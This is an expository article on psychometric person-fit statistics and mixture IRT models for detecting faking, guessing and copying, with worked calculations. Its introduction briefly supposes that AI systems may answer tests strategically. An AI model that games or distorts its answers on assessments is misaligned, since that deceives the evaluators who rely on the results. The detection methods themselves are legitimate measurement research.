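# Person-Fit Statistics and Mixture IRT Models for Detecting Aberrant Responders

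## Answer patterns, measurement models and aberrant responders

Person-fit statistics and mixture item response models are two families of methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement. Both are used to detect aberrant responders, people who produce their answers in a different way than the test assumes, such as an examinee who copied from a neighbour or a job applicant who described an ideal employee instead of himself. A person-fit statistic measures how well one person's pattern of answers agrees with a model or with other people's answers. A mixture model sorts people into groups that are not directly observed, such as honest and faking. Researchers developed these methods for human test-takers. A newer question is whether they also work on AI systems, which may have their own reasons to answer strategically.

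Suppose that Ruth and Paul take an arithmetic test of 16 items, ordered from easiest to hardest, and each gets 8 right. Ruth passes the eight easiest items and Paul the eight hardest. The obvious interpretation of Ruth's score is that she can do arithmetic up to a certain level of difficulty. Paul's score has no obvious interpretation, because someone who can do long division can ordinarily add single digits too. He may have filled in the wrong rows of the answer sheet, or got hold of the answers to the second half. Either way, there is little reason to treat his score as a measure of the same ability as Ruth's.

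Real cases are less extreme. *Guessing and the Rasch Model* describes an examinee who answered 8 of 50 items correctly. She failed all 15 of the easiest items but passed 4 of the 21 medium ones and 4 of the 14 hardest. For six of the eight items she passed, her probability of success under the Rasch model was below one in ten. She most likely guessed at random, in which case her score carries almost no information about what she knows.

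### The measurement model

Calling Paul's pattern improbable requires probabilities, and item response theory (IRT) supplies them. Its models give the probability of each answer from the properties of the item and the respondent's trait level, the position of that person on the unobserved quality that the test measures. The usual symbol for the trait level is θ (theta). In the simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised, an item has one property, its difficulty b:

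P(pass) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Trait level and difficulty lie on the same scale, in units called logits. A person whose trait level equals an item's difficulty has a 0.5 probability of passing it. The probability is 0.88 for a person two logits above the difficulty and 0.12 for a person two logits below it.

The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability climbs around b:

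P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

The 1.7 is only a scaling constant. The discrimination, a, determines how surprising a wrong answer is. A person whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty fails it 30% of the time if a is 0.5, but 7% of the time if a is 1.5.

To calculate the probability of a whole answer pattern, the models assume local independence, meaning that among people with the same trait level, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. The probability of a pattern is then the product of the probabilities of its answers. Under the Rasch model, a person at θ = 0 has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78, of passing an easy item (b = −2) and failing a hard one (b = 2). The reverse pattern has probability 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014, so it is about 55 times less likely. If the 16 items of the arithmetic test lie 0.4 logits apart, Ruth's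 pattern is about 130 billion times as probable as Paul's. This ratio is the same at any trait level because Ruth and Paul passed the same number of items.

Ruth's pattern is a little too neat. The model is probabilistic, so we should expect a mix of passes and failures on items near a person's own level. Winsteps' *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a help page for a program that fits Rasch models, lists typical answer strings with a diagnosis for each. All the strings below have 8 right answers out of 16.

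| Answers, easiest item first (1 = right) | Diagnosis | Where the oddity lies |
|---|---|---|
| 111 0110110100 000 | As modelled | None: passes thin out as the items get harder |
| 111 1111100000 000 | Deterministic | No disorder at all (Ruth) |
| 011 1111110000 000 | Carelessness | A failure on the easiest item |
| 111 1111000000 001 | Lucky guess | A pass on the hardest item |
| 111 1000011110 000 | Special knowledge | A run of passes among harder items |
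| 101 0101010101 010 | Response set or wrong key | Answers alternate whatever the difficulty |
| 000 0000011111 111 | Miscoding | Easy items failed, hard ones passed (Paul) |

Personality questionnaires have no right answers, but the same formulas apply. "Passing" an item becomes endorsing it, which means choosing the answer that indicates more of the trait. Difficulty becomes location, the trait level at which a person is as likely to endorse the item as not. Most people will agree that they usually keep appointments, but far fewer will agree that they have never been late, so the second statement has a higher location on a conscientiousness scale. When an item has more than two options, researchers have to decide which ones count as endorsement. Zickar and Drasgow (1996), in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*, scored the top option of three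 as 1 and the other two as 0. This discards information, so they also fitted models that keep every option separate.

### Kinds of aberrant answering

*Careless answering* makes able people miss easy items, which usually lowers their ability scores a little. On a questionnaire, the score of a person who ticks boxes at random tends to move towards the middle of the scale, whatever their trait level. Misaligning the answer sheet, so that the answer to item 10 goes in the space for item 11 and so on, has similar effects on the answer pattern and can ruin the score.

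*Guessing* raises the scores of weak examinees by giving them correct answers on items that are too hard for them. The position of these answers in the test can also be informative. One examinee in *Guessing and the Rasch Model* made lucky guesses only towards the end, from about item 31. He had apparently run out of time and filled in the same option wherever no right answer was obvious.

*Copying* also raises the score. An examinee who copies a few answers from a more able neighbour passes some items well above his level while still failing easier ones that he did alone.

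*Faking* is the deliberate distortion of answers to make a desired impression. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, distinguishes it from careless responding, response styles (such as a preference for extreme options) and self-deception because these are unintentional. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, adopt an existing list of four types of faker. Fraudulent fakers answer the opposite of what they believe about themselves, while exaggerators embellish the truth. Some applicants ignore the self and answer as they think the organisation would like, and others present the reputation they intend to have in the job.

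*Faking good* raises scores on desirable traits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* reports that it raises a group's mean and narrows the spread. Because people fake to different degrees, it also changes their rank order. Its effect on an individual's response pattern depends on how evenly the person fakes. Zickar and Drasgow describe the case that favors detection, in which a respondent answers honestly on items that someone could check but gives the desirable answer on transparent ones, producing an inconsistent pattern. An even shift on every item would not produce this inconsistency. Faking can also break local independence, because a second influence besides the trait pushes many answers in the same direction. Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, note that this inflates correlations between items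 and between scales.

*Faking bad* means feigning an illness or an incapacity. It raises scores on symptom scales and lowers scores on ability tests. People who feign illness tend to report too many symptoms, including some that hardly any patient reports. Someone who deliberately fails items on an ability test without regard to their difficulty will miss easy ones, so the answers may look merely careless.

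A consistency check that detects one of these behaviours can miss another. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire, has a scale for inconsistent answers. In an experiment that Zickar and Drasgow describe, the scale identified people who had filled in the answer sheet without seeing the questions, but people simulating a psychological disturbance scored no differently on it from honest respondents. Fakers read the items, so their answers can be highly consistent.

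### From the scalogram to appropriateness measurement

In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed the scalogram, a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, ordered from easiest to hardest. On a perfect Guttman scale, every row is a run of passes followed by a run of failures, so the total score determines every answer. A Guttman error is a pair of items where the person fails the easier item and passes the harder one. Ruth has no Guttman errors, while Paul has 64, the maximum for a score of 8 out of 16.

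Clinical psychologists were meanwhile trying to detect dishonest answers by other means. The MMPI, for example, included special scales for this. Its L scale consists of statements such as "I read all the editorials in the newspaper every day", which few people can truthfully affirm, so someone who affirms several of them is probably not being honest. Zickar and Drasgow call such techniques external, because the evidence comes from items other than those that measure the trait, and they point out that coaching could teach people to evade them. Internal techniques use only the answers to the items that measure the trait.

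The internal approach got its first name from Levine and Rubin (1979), in *Measuring the Appropriateness of Multiple-Choice Test Scores*. They argued that a student may be so unlike other students that an aptitude score is not an appropriate measure of his ability, and they asked whether the pattern of answers could reveal this. They tried several indicators on a simulation of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance examination. Besides cheating, their applications included misaligned answer sheets, poor test-taking strategies and exceptional creativity, all of which may well make the score too low. A misfitting pattern is therefore a reason to doubt the score, but by itself it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

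Researchers applied "appropriateness measurement" mostly to ability tests until around 1990, when psychologists began to fit item response models to personality questionnaires. Reise and Waller applied a person-fit statistic to one in 1993, but they did not know independently which respondents were aberrant, so they could not check whether the statistic had flagged the right people. Zickar and Drasgow could check this because their data came from an experiment in which US Army researchers had told some respondents to answer honestly and others to make themselves look good.

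### Hit rates, false positives and base rates

When researchers know which respondents faked and which were honest, they can measure a method's performance with two rates. The hit rate, or power, is the share of aberrant responders that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest respondents that it flags. Judging a method requires both, because a method that flags everybody has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

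Most methods produce a score, and the user picks a cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers both the hit rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a method flags honest and aberrant people equally often, its curve lies on the diagonal. A better method's curve lies further above it. Results for one MMPI index, the difference between two of the test's special scales, illustrate the trade-off. In one study that Zickar and Drasgow cite, the index flagged 92% of the people feigning illness and 13% of the honest sample. In another, it flagged 58% and 1%.

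Such figures also depend on who is in the two groups. Zickar and Drasgow mention a study of faking good with a 67% hit rate at a 1% false positive rate. The fakers were college students, and the honest group was a mixed sample of adults, so some of that success may have come from distinguishing students from other adults.

Test users usually want to know how likely it is that a flagged person is faking. This depends on the base rate, the share of aberrant responders among all who take the test. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test takers fake, and the method has a hit rate of 92% and a false-positive rate of 13%. It flags 276 fakers and 91 honest people, so about 75% of its flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 fake, the same method flags 46 fakers and about 124 honest people, and only about 27% of its flags are correct. When a kind of aberrance is rare, the false-positive rate must be very low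 for a flag to be worth acting on.

### How common faking is

A literature review that Seitz and Ulitzsch cite concluded that roughly 30% of job applicants fake their answers, give or take 10 percentage points. Nobody can observe faking directly, so every such estimate relies on an indirect method.

One way to detect faking is to test the same people twice. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had applied for a job to complete the same personality measure again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher as applicants, depending on the confidence interval used. Scores vary between sittings even without faking, and the larger the rise a researcher requires before calling it faking, the fewer people are classified as fakers.

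Researchers can also estimate how many people fake by asking them in a way that protects each respondent. In the randomized response technique, a private chance event, such as the roll of a die, decides whether the respondent answers the sensitive question or simply says yes. No single "yes" is then incriminating, but the researcher knows the odds and can estimate the share of true admissions in the group. If one person in six has to say yes and 43% of all respondents do, the share p of true admissions solves 0.43 = 1/6 + (5/6)p, which gives about 32%. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser, 2025) cites a study of American applicants that used this technique and found that 32% exaggerate their good points. Surveys of admitted faking give higher figures. *Detecting faking-good response style in personality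 questionnaires with four choice alternatives* cites figures of up to 63%, and 60% for playing down negative traits, which many people would hardly count as faking.

A third method is to include items that no one can truthfully endorse. Anderson and colleagues (1984), whose study Zickar and Drasgow describe, asked applicants about their experience with invented tasks, such as "matrixing solvency files". Almost half claimed to have done at least one of them, and those applicants also inflated their experience with real tasks.

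In contrast, Hogan and colleagues (2007) found only trivial increases when they compared rejected applicants' original scores with their scores on reapplying six months later. Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, says that 95% of applicants had unchanged scores. But the applicants wanted the job both times, so the finding fits equal faking on both occasions just as well as no faking. Tett and Simonet add that other retests under applicant conditions did find sizeable increases. The retest under honest instructions is better evidence, and 30% seems a fair working figure for hiring, though it depends on how faking is defined. It should not be applied to settings where people have less to gain.

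### Two approaches

The two families of methods treat the base rate differently. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable one respondent's answers would be if the model for honest answering were true of that person. It requires no assumptions about what aberrant respondents are doing or how many there are, so a flag does not distinguish a faker from a guesser. A mixture model assumes that the population consists of latent classes, groups that have to be inferred from the answers, each with its own measurement model. Fitting it yields an estimate of how large each class is, as Seitz and colleagues explain, along with each person's probability of belonging to it. The analysis therefore produces an estimate of the base rate. However, the analyst must work out what the classes represent, and a class labeled "faking" may consist of people who merely like extreme answers.

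## How person-fit statistics are computed

Some person-fit statistics compare a respondent's answers with those of everyone else who took the test, while others use the probabilities from an item response model.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla take a test of eight Rasch items with difficulties −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Each of them passes four. With the easiest item first and 1 for a right answer, these are their patterns:

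- Anna: 11110000
- Ben: 11010100
- Carla: 01010101

Under the Rasch model, everyone with the same total score gets the same estimated trait level, the θ at which the expected score equals the actual score. The difficulties here are symmetrical around 0, so a score of 4 gives an estimate of 0. At that level, the probabilities of passing the eight items are 0.88, 0.82, 0.73, 0.62, 0.38, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 4. Anna, Ben and Carla therefore get the same estimate, even though their response patterns differ.

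### Guttman errors

The simplest statistic, G, is the number of Guttman errors in a pattern. Anna has none. Ben has 3, because he fails the third item but passes the fourth and sixth, and fails the fifth but passes the sixth. Carla has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10.

The largest possible G depends on the score. For a person who passes S of I items it is S(I − S), which is 16 for a score of 4 out of 8 but only 7 for a score of 1 or 7. To compare people with different scores, researchers divide by this maximum:

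Gnormed = G / (S(I − S))

The result runs from 0 to 1, and high values mean misfit. Ben's is 0.19 and Carla's is 0.63.

Gnormed is undefined for a person who passes every item or none, because the maximum number of Guttman errors is then zero. This matters for detecting faking, because a respondent who gives the desirable answer to every statement leaves no pattern to judge. Perfect and zero scores are not always rare. *Person Fit* (Tendeiro, 2025), the manual for the PerFit software package, supplies data from a Dutch questionnaire on feelings of inadequacy. Of the 866 respondents, 60 agreed with all 28 statements or with none, and the data set leaves them out.

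G also weights all item pairs equally. If a person passes only one of two items with difficulties 0 and 0.01, it is almost equally likely to be either one. Yet passing the harder one adds as much to G as failing the easiest item on the test and passing the hardest.

### U3 and HT

The Dutch psychologist Henk van der Flier's U3 takes the distance between items into account. If a proportion p of the group passes an item, the log-odds of that item are ln(p / (1 − p)). Let L be the sum of the log-odds over the items that a respondent passed. Then

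U3 = (Lmax − L) / (Lmax − Lmin)

where Lmax is the sum for a person with the same score who passed only the easiest items, and Lmin the sum for one who passed only the hardest.

Suppose 100 other people took the test, and 88, 82, 73, 62, 38, 27, 18 and 12 of them passed the eight items, in order. The log-odds are then about 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. L is 5 for Anna, 3 for Ben and −1 for Carla, and its minimum is −5. Their U3 values are therefore 0, 0.2 and 0.6. As with G, high values mean misfit.

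HT, which Klaas Sijtsma proposed in 1986, measures how well a respondent's answers covary with everyone else's. The covariance of two respondents is the share of items that both passed, minus the product of their separate pass rates. HT adds up these covariances and divides by the largest sum that the total scores allow:

HT = Σ cov(respondent, other) / Σ max cov(respondent, other)

Suppose the 100 others also passed four items each. Two people who each pass half the items can have a covariance of at most 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the largest possible sum is 25. The others passed Anna's four items a total of 88 + 82 + 73 + 62 = 305 times. Her covariances therefore add up to 305/8 − 25 = 13.125, and dividing this by 25 gives her an HT of 0.53. Ben's HT is 0.30 and Carla's is −0.09.

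Low values of HT indicate misfit. Random answers give a value near 0, and answers that tend to go in the opposite direction from the rest of the group's give a negative value. Anna's value is well below 1 despite her perfect Guttman pattern, because the other people's answers are less orderly than hers.

In 2003, George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics and found that a cut-off of 0.22 worked best for HT. In *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, Linacre (2012) was less sure that one value suits every test. In his informal analyses, HT correlated at about −0.9 with infit, one of the mean-square statistics described below, but he could not find an infit value that corresponded to an HT of 0.22. He suggested running a small simulation to set the cut-off for each data set.

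G, U3 and HT need no item response model, which is an advantage when no model fits well. However, they compare each person's answers with those of the group, which includes any aberrant responders. If most job applicants exaggerate on the same statements, those statements look easy to endorse, and an honest applicant may look aberrant. A model-based statistic has the same weakness if the analyst estimates the item difficulties from the applicants' own answers.

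### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit start from the residual, the difference between the actual answer X (1 or 0) and its probability P. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, define both. The first step is to square each residual and divide it by the variance of the answer:

z² = (X − P)² / (P(1 − P))

Outfit is the plain average of z² over the items. Infit weights each z² by the item's variance, which simplifies to

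infit = Σ(X − P)² / ΣP(1 − P)

The infit and outfit mean squares both have an expected value of 1. Higher values mean that a person's answers are more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean that they are more regular.

In the Rasch model, z² is e^d for an unexpected answer and e^−d for an expected one, where d is the distance between the trait level and the item's difficulty. Carla fails the easiest item and passes the hardest, both at a distance of 2, so each of these answers contributes e², or 7.4. Her other six answers contribute a total of 7.1. Her outfit is therefore 21.9/8 = 2.73, compared with 0.92 for Ben and 0.33 for Anna.

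Outfit reacts most strongly to unexpected responses on items far from the person's level, and infit to unexpected response patterns on items close to it. Dan and Eve, two more people with a score of 4, each have 4 Guttman errors. Dan fails the easiest item but passes the next four (01111000), as a careless person might. Eve passes the two easiest items and fails the two hardest, as expected, but she fails the third and fourth items and passes the harder fifth and sixth (11001100). Dan's outfit is 1.37 and his infit is 1.12, whereas Eve's are 1.18 and 1.41.

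Linacre (2002) gives the usual guidelines in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*. He regards values between 0.5 and 1.5 as productive for measurement, those from 1.5 to 2.0 as unproductive but harmless, and those above 2.0 as damaging. Other researchers are stricter. Lawrence Rudner and colleagues rejected patterns with an infit above 1.20 when they analysed the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test of American pupils. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* (Rudner and Wright, 1995) reports that infit in those data had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If infit was normally distributed, the 1.20 rule would reject about 9% of pupils.

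A mean square measures the size of the misfit but not its statistical significance. An outfit of 1.5 may well occur by chance on 8 items but is much less likely to on 200. Programs therefore also convert mean squares to z-scores, and Linacre treats a z-score of 2 or more as noticeably unpredictable. Carla's outfit converts to a z-score of about 2.4.

The mean squares can also be used to correct the reported precision of a score. Linacre and Wright multiply the standard error of the trait level by the square root of infit or outfit, whichever is larger, if that mean square exceeds 1. This would raise Carla's standard error from 0.85 to 1.41 logits.

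### The standardized log-likelihood, lz

The log-likelihood of a pattern is the logarithm of its probability under the model:

l = Σ[X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

It is −2.23 for Anna, −4.23 for Ben and −8.23 for Carla. On its own, l is hard to interpret because it depends on the number of items and on the trait level. Drasgow, Levine and E. A. Williams therefore standardized it in 1985. They subtracted the value to expect from a person who answers as the model assumes, and divided by the standard deviation:

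lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

E(l) = Σ[P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Var(l) = ΣP(1 − P)[ln(P / (1 − P))]²

At θ = 0, the log-likelihood for the eight items has an expected value of −4.17 and a variance of 2.02, so its standard deviation is 1.42. Carla's lz is (−8.23 + 4.17) / 1.42 = −2.86. Ben's is −0.04, because his log-likelihood is almost exactly the expected value, and Anna's is 1.36.

Low values of lz indicate misfit. The usual cut-off is −1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below it. But lz is only approximately normal, and Tendeiro notes that the approximation requires the true trait level rather than an estimate. A corrected version, lz*, addresses this problem. In the example, the exact distribution can be calculated, because there are only 70 ways to pass four of the eight items and the Rasch model gives the probability of each. Among people with a score of 4 who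 answer as the model assumes, 0.9% would have an lz as low as Carla's, compared with 0.2% under the normal approximation.

Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, treats lz, infit and outfit as members of one family. Each is a weighted sum of residuals, with weights that depend on P, but the weights grow at different rates as an item gets further from the person's level. In the example, the easiest item has about 3 times the weight of the fourth item in infit, 4 times in lz and 7 times in outfit. The three statistics will therefore usually agree about a pattern like Carla's but may disagree about one like Dan's.

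| Statistic | Anna | Ben | Carla | Sign of misfit | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 3 | 10 | High | From simulation |
| Gnormed | 0 | 0.19 | 0.63 | High | From simulation |
| U3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | High | From simulation |
| HT | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.09 | Low | 0.22, or from simulation |
| Infit | 0.38 | 1.06 | 2.17 | High (low = too regular) | 1.5; strictly, 1.2 |
| Outfit | 0.33 | 0.92 | 2.73 | High (low = too regular) | 1.5 |
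| lz | 1.36 | −0.04 | −2.86 | Low | −1.645 |

PerFit, a package for the statistical language R, is the current implementation of all of these except infit and outfit, which Rasch programs such as Winsteps report. Its latest version dates from April 2025. To find a cut-off, PerFit generates 1,000 answer patterns that fit the model or the group's pass rates, calculates the statistic for each, and finds the value that separates the most extreme 5% from the rest. It then resamples the 1,000 values many times and takes the median of the resulting cut-offs. The user can choose a stricter level than 5%.

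The number of respondents flagged by a cut-off like this needs to be compared with the number expected if everyone answered as the model assumes. In the manual's example, HT at the 1% level flags 7 of the 806 Dutch adolescents who remain in the inadequacy data, and about 8 would be expected. So the seven flags give no reason to think that anyone in the sample answered aberrantly, though some of the seven may be worth a closer look.

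### Rating scales

Many questionnaire items offer several ordered options, such as "disagree", "unsure" and "agree", scored 0, 1 and 2. To count Guttman errors on these items, researchers break each item into steps, each with its own difficulty. Scoring at least 1 is one step, and scoring 2 is another.

Suppose that 90% of a group reach the first step of statement X and 60% reach the second, while 70% reach the first step of statement Y and 20% reach the second. From easiest to hardest, the steps are X1, Y1, X2 and Y2. Respondents with the same total score of 2 can have different numbers of errors. A respondent who scores 1 on both statements passes the two easiest steps and has no errors. One who scores 2 on X and 0 on Y has one error, because she passes X2 but fails the easier Y1. One who scores 0 on X and 2 on Y has three errors.

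U3 extends to rating scales through the same steps. For lz, the analyst replaces the probability of passing with the probability of the option the respondent chose, under a model for ordered options such as the graded response model. Infit and outfit use the same formulas, with the expected rating in place of P and the variance of the rating in place of P(1 − P). PerFit has rating-scale versions of G, Gnormed, U3 and lz, but not of HT.

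Items with more response options provide more information, but they also let response styles affect the answers. Linacre notes in *Diagnosing Misfit* that overusing the extreme options makes a response pattern noisy, while overusing the middle options makes it too regular. An honest person who tends to answer "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" may therefore look aberrant.

### Patterns that are too regular

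Anna's pattern is the most probable one for her score, and her lz is the highest possible for a score of 4. But her outfit of 0.33 is below Linacre's lower limit of 0.5. Answers this orderly *overfit* the model, meaning they contain less randomness than it predicts.

Linacre and Wright object to a perfect pattern because of what happens if you split Anna's test into an easy half and a hard half. She passes everything on the first and nothing on the second, so her estimated ability would be infinitely high on the easy half and infinitely low on the hard half. They also point out that something other than her ability, such as a time limit, may cause the sharp transition. Rudner and Wright describe slow, careful workers who get everything right until time runs out and then fail the rest. If the harder items come last, their patterns are too regular. A curriculum can have the same effect when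 pupils have mastered everything they were taught and the test goes on to material they never saw.

Strategic answering could also produce overfit. A faker who decides how good to appear, then claims every virtue up to that level and none beyond it, would produce Anna's pattern. A one-sided test that flags only low values of lz or high values of G would miss this person.

A two-sided test of lz would help only if there are many items. On the eight-item test, 32% of people who score 4 and answer as the model assumes would produce Anna's exact pattern. Her lz of 1.36 is the highest possible for her score, but it is still below 1.645, the upper 5% point of the normal distribution. Even Ruth's perfect pattern on the 16-item arithmetic test has an lz of only 1.54. Most analysts also worry less about overfit because it does little harm to the score. Linacre and Wright say that low values reduce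 precision without changing the meaning of the measure. That view is sensible when the aim is good measurement, but less so when it is to catch someone who is managing the impression they make.

### What a flag leaves open

Every statistic in the table would flag Carla, or at least place her at the suspicious end of its range, but none identifies the cause. She failed the first and third items, which should have been easy for her, and passed the sixth and eighth, which should have been hard. On an ability test, she might be an able person who was careless at the start, or a weak one who copied two answers from a neighbour. On a questionnaire, she might have exaggerated on the two most flattering statements. She might also be honest but unusual. For example, she might forget appointments but never have been late for work because she lives next door to the office.

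The same misfit can require opposite corrections to the score, depending on its explanation. Linacre recommends treating the suspect answers as missing and checking how the estimated trait level changes. If Carla copied the answer to the hardest item, removing that answer lowers her estimate from 0 to −0.69. If she failed the easiest item through carelessness, removing that answer raises her estimate from 0 to 0.69.

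Misfit often has an innocent explanation. In the American assessment data, Rudner and Wright found that many more pupils misfitted because of careless errors or incomplete answers than because of lucky guesses. Calculator items also misfitted, perhaps because able pupils made mistakes with calculators that they would not have made by hand. Linacre adds that pupils from a different curriculum and unusual clinical groups can have high infit. To favour one explanation over the others, an analyst needs either a statistic that tests for a specific alternative, such as the likelihood-ratio index, or more evidence about where in the test the misfit occurs.

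### Locating the misfit

A *person response curve* plots one respondent's chance of passing against item difficulty. The curve should fall as the items get harder. A crude version has only two points. Under the model, a person at θ = 0 is expected to pass 76% of the four easier items and 24% of the four harder ones. Ben passes 75% and 25%, while Carla passes half of each, so her curve is flat. A dip at the easy end suggests carelessness, and a rise at the hard end suggests guessing, copying or special knowledge.

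PerFit draws a smooth version of the curve, whose height at each difficulty is a weighted average of the answers to items of similar difficulty. The user sets the width of the range to average over. The curve follows every chance success and failure if the range is too narrow, and flattens out the misfit if it is too wide. Tendeiro cites simulations that support widths between 0.07 and 0.11 on PerFit's difficulty scale, which runs from 0 to 1. PerFit can also draw bands around the curve to show its uncertainty, which is large on a short test.

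A *CUSUM chart*, a tool from industrial quality control, takes the items in the order the respondent met them rather than in order of difficulty. The analyst adds up the residuals (X − P) in that order and plots the running total. When the model holds, the total fluctuates around zero. A long climb indicates a run of unexpected successes, and a long fall indicates a run of unexpected failures.

The chart can distinguish cases with the same lz. If Carla took the items in order of difficulty, her running total would go up and down without a clear trend and stay within 1.43 of zero. If the four items she passed came first, starting with the hardest, the total would instead climb to 2.17 by the middle of the test and fall back to zero by the end. That shape would suggest that something changed halfway, for example that she had seen the first page in advance or had become tired by the second.

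Faking on a questionnaire depends more on what a statement asks than on where it appears, so the analyst can group the residuals by content and compare statements whose desirable answer is obvious with statements where it is not. If a respondent endorses far more of the first group than their other answers predict, that is a more specific reason to suspect faking than a low lz, although honest respondents can also answer the two groups differently.

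## What statistical theory says can and cannot be detected

The usual 5% cut-off for lz, −1.645, assumes a normal distribution, which lz follows only if the analyst knows each person's true trait level and the test has infinitely many items. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, explain that using estimated trait levels makes lz flag fewer than 5% of honest people, while using a finite number of items can make it flag more than 5%.

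### Estimating the trait level

The analyst estimates the trait level from the same answers being checked for misfit, choosing the level that makes those answers most probable. The estimate therefore absorbs part of any deviation from the model. As a result, lz varies less among honest people than it would under a standard normal distribution, and fewer than 5% of them fall below −1.645. This makes the test conservative, so it misses aberrant responders whom a correctly set cut-off would catch.

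The correction that turns lz into lz* comes from the statistician Tom Snijders, who published it in 2001. Sinharay reaches the same result by a shorter route, in the corrected version of his paper. He starts from the numerator of lz, which is a weighted sum of residuals:

W = Σ(X − P)w, where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

At the true trait level θ, W has a mean of zero and a variance of ΣP(1 − P)w². To find the variance when an estimate, θ̂, replaces θ, let P′ be the slope of an item's probability curve at θ, and let I be the test information, ΣP′² / (P(1 − P)). On a long test, θ̂ has a sampling variance of about 1/I.

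Replacing θ with θ̂ changes each probability by about P′(θ̂ − θ), so

W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ)ΣP′w

The weights change too, but this matters little because they multiply residuals that average out to zero. The error of the estimate depends on the same residuals:

θ̂ − θ ≈ (1/I) Σ(X − P)P′ / (P(1 − P))

Substituting the second expression into the first gives a new weighted sum of residuals. The answers are independent at a given trait level, so the variances of the terms simply add up, and the total simplifies to

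Var W(θ̂) ≈ ΣP(1 − P)w² − (ΣP′w)² / I

To get lz*, the analyst divides W by the square root of this smaller variance. The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so estimating the trait level cannot increase the variance in this approximation. Snijders found in simulations that the variance of lz shrinks more as the trait level moves from 0 to 2, and Sinharay's formula explains why. At higher levels the estimate is less precise, and w is positive for more items, so ΣP′w grows.

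In the Rasch model, P′ equals P(1 − P) and w equals θ − b. On the eight-item test that Anna, Ben and Carla took, a score of 4 gives an ability estimate of 0, and each easy item is paired with a hard item equally far from 0. The contributions of each pair to ΣP′w cancel, so the correction is zero and Carla's lz* equals her lz, −2.86.

The correction matters for a person who passes six of the eight items, whose ability estimate is about 1.54. The uncorrected variance is 1.93, ΣP′w is 0.83 and I is 1.15, so the formula subtracts 0.60 and leaves 1.33. The standard deviation of lz is about 0.83 instead of 1. If lz followed a normal curve with that spread, only 2.4% of honest people would fall below −1.645.

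For Rasch items, the corrected variance can also be written as

ΣP(1 − P)(b − b̄)²

where b̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by P(1 − P). In other words, the variance that remains is the spread of the item difficulties. If all the items are equally difficult, nothing remains. At the Rasch estimate the residuals add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same weight still gives zero. Every pattern with a given total is then equally probable, and no pattern can misfit. Someone who passes the first four of eight such items gets the same lz as someone who passes the last four. To use lz at all, an analyst needs items that differ in difficulty.

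### Short tests

On a short test, lz has a long tail on the low side even among honest people, as Gorney and colleagues illustrate with 12 items. Because of this skew and the reduced variance, a strict cut-off flags too many honest people and a lenient one flags too few. Snijders's corrected statistic, lz*, restores the variance but leaves the skew, so it still flags too many people at the 1% and 2% levels, as Gorney and colleagues note.

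On the eight-item test, there are 28 ways to pass six items, and the Rasch model gives the exact probability of each. Among honest people with that score, lz flags 3.0% at the nominal 5% level and 0.7% at the 1% level, while lz* flags 6.6% and 3.0%. An analyst who chose lz* at the 1% level to protect honest people with this score would flag three times as many of them as intended.

Eight items is very few, and the error shrinks as the test gets longer. In simulations without misfit, Sinharay found that lz* flagged 1.7% of examinees at the 1% level on a 12-item test and 1.3% on a 72-item test. He traced part of the excess to an adjustment to the mean of W that Snijders's paper includes for trait estimates other than maximum likelihood. Textbooks and the PerFit package adopted this adjustment, but Sinharay shows that it is a mistake, because the mean is already zero on a long test. With one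 of these trait estimates, leaving out the adjustment lowered the 12-item rate from 1.6% to 1.2%.

Gorney and colleagues propose three corrections that account for both the estimated trait level and the skew without simulating extra data. In their simulations, the corrections controlled false positives and retained reasonable power.

### The most powerful test

An accurate false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a good hit rate. If lz and other statistics fail to detect some kind of cheating, a better statistic might still succeed. Levine and Drasgow (1984) raised this problem in *Performance Envelopes and Optimal Appropriateness Measurement* and solved it with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses.

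Suppose there is a model of honest answering and a model of aberrant answering, and each gives a probability to every answer pattern u. The likelihood-ratio index is

LR(u) = P_aberrant(u) / P_honest(u)

By the lemma, no rule with the same false-positive rate has a higher hit rate than flagging everyone whose LR exceeds a cut-off. Each response pattern that a rule flags adds its probability among honest people to the false-positive rate and its probability among aberrant people to the hit rate. The LR is the second probability divided by the first, so flagging the patterns with the highest LR first gives the most hits for a given false-positive rate.

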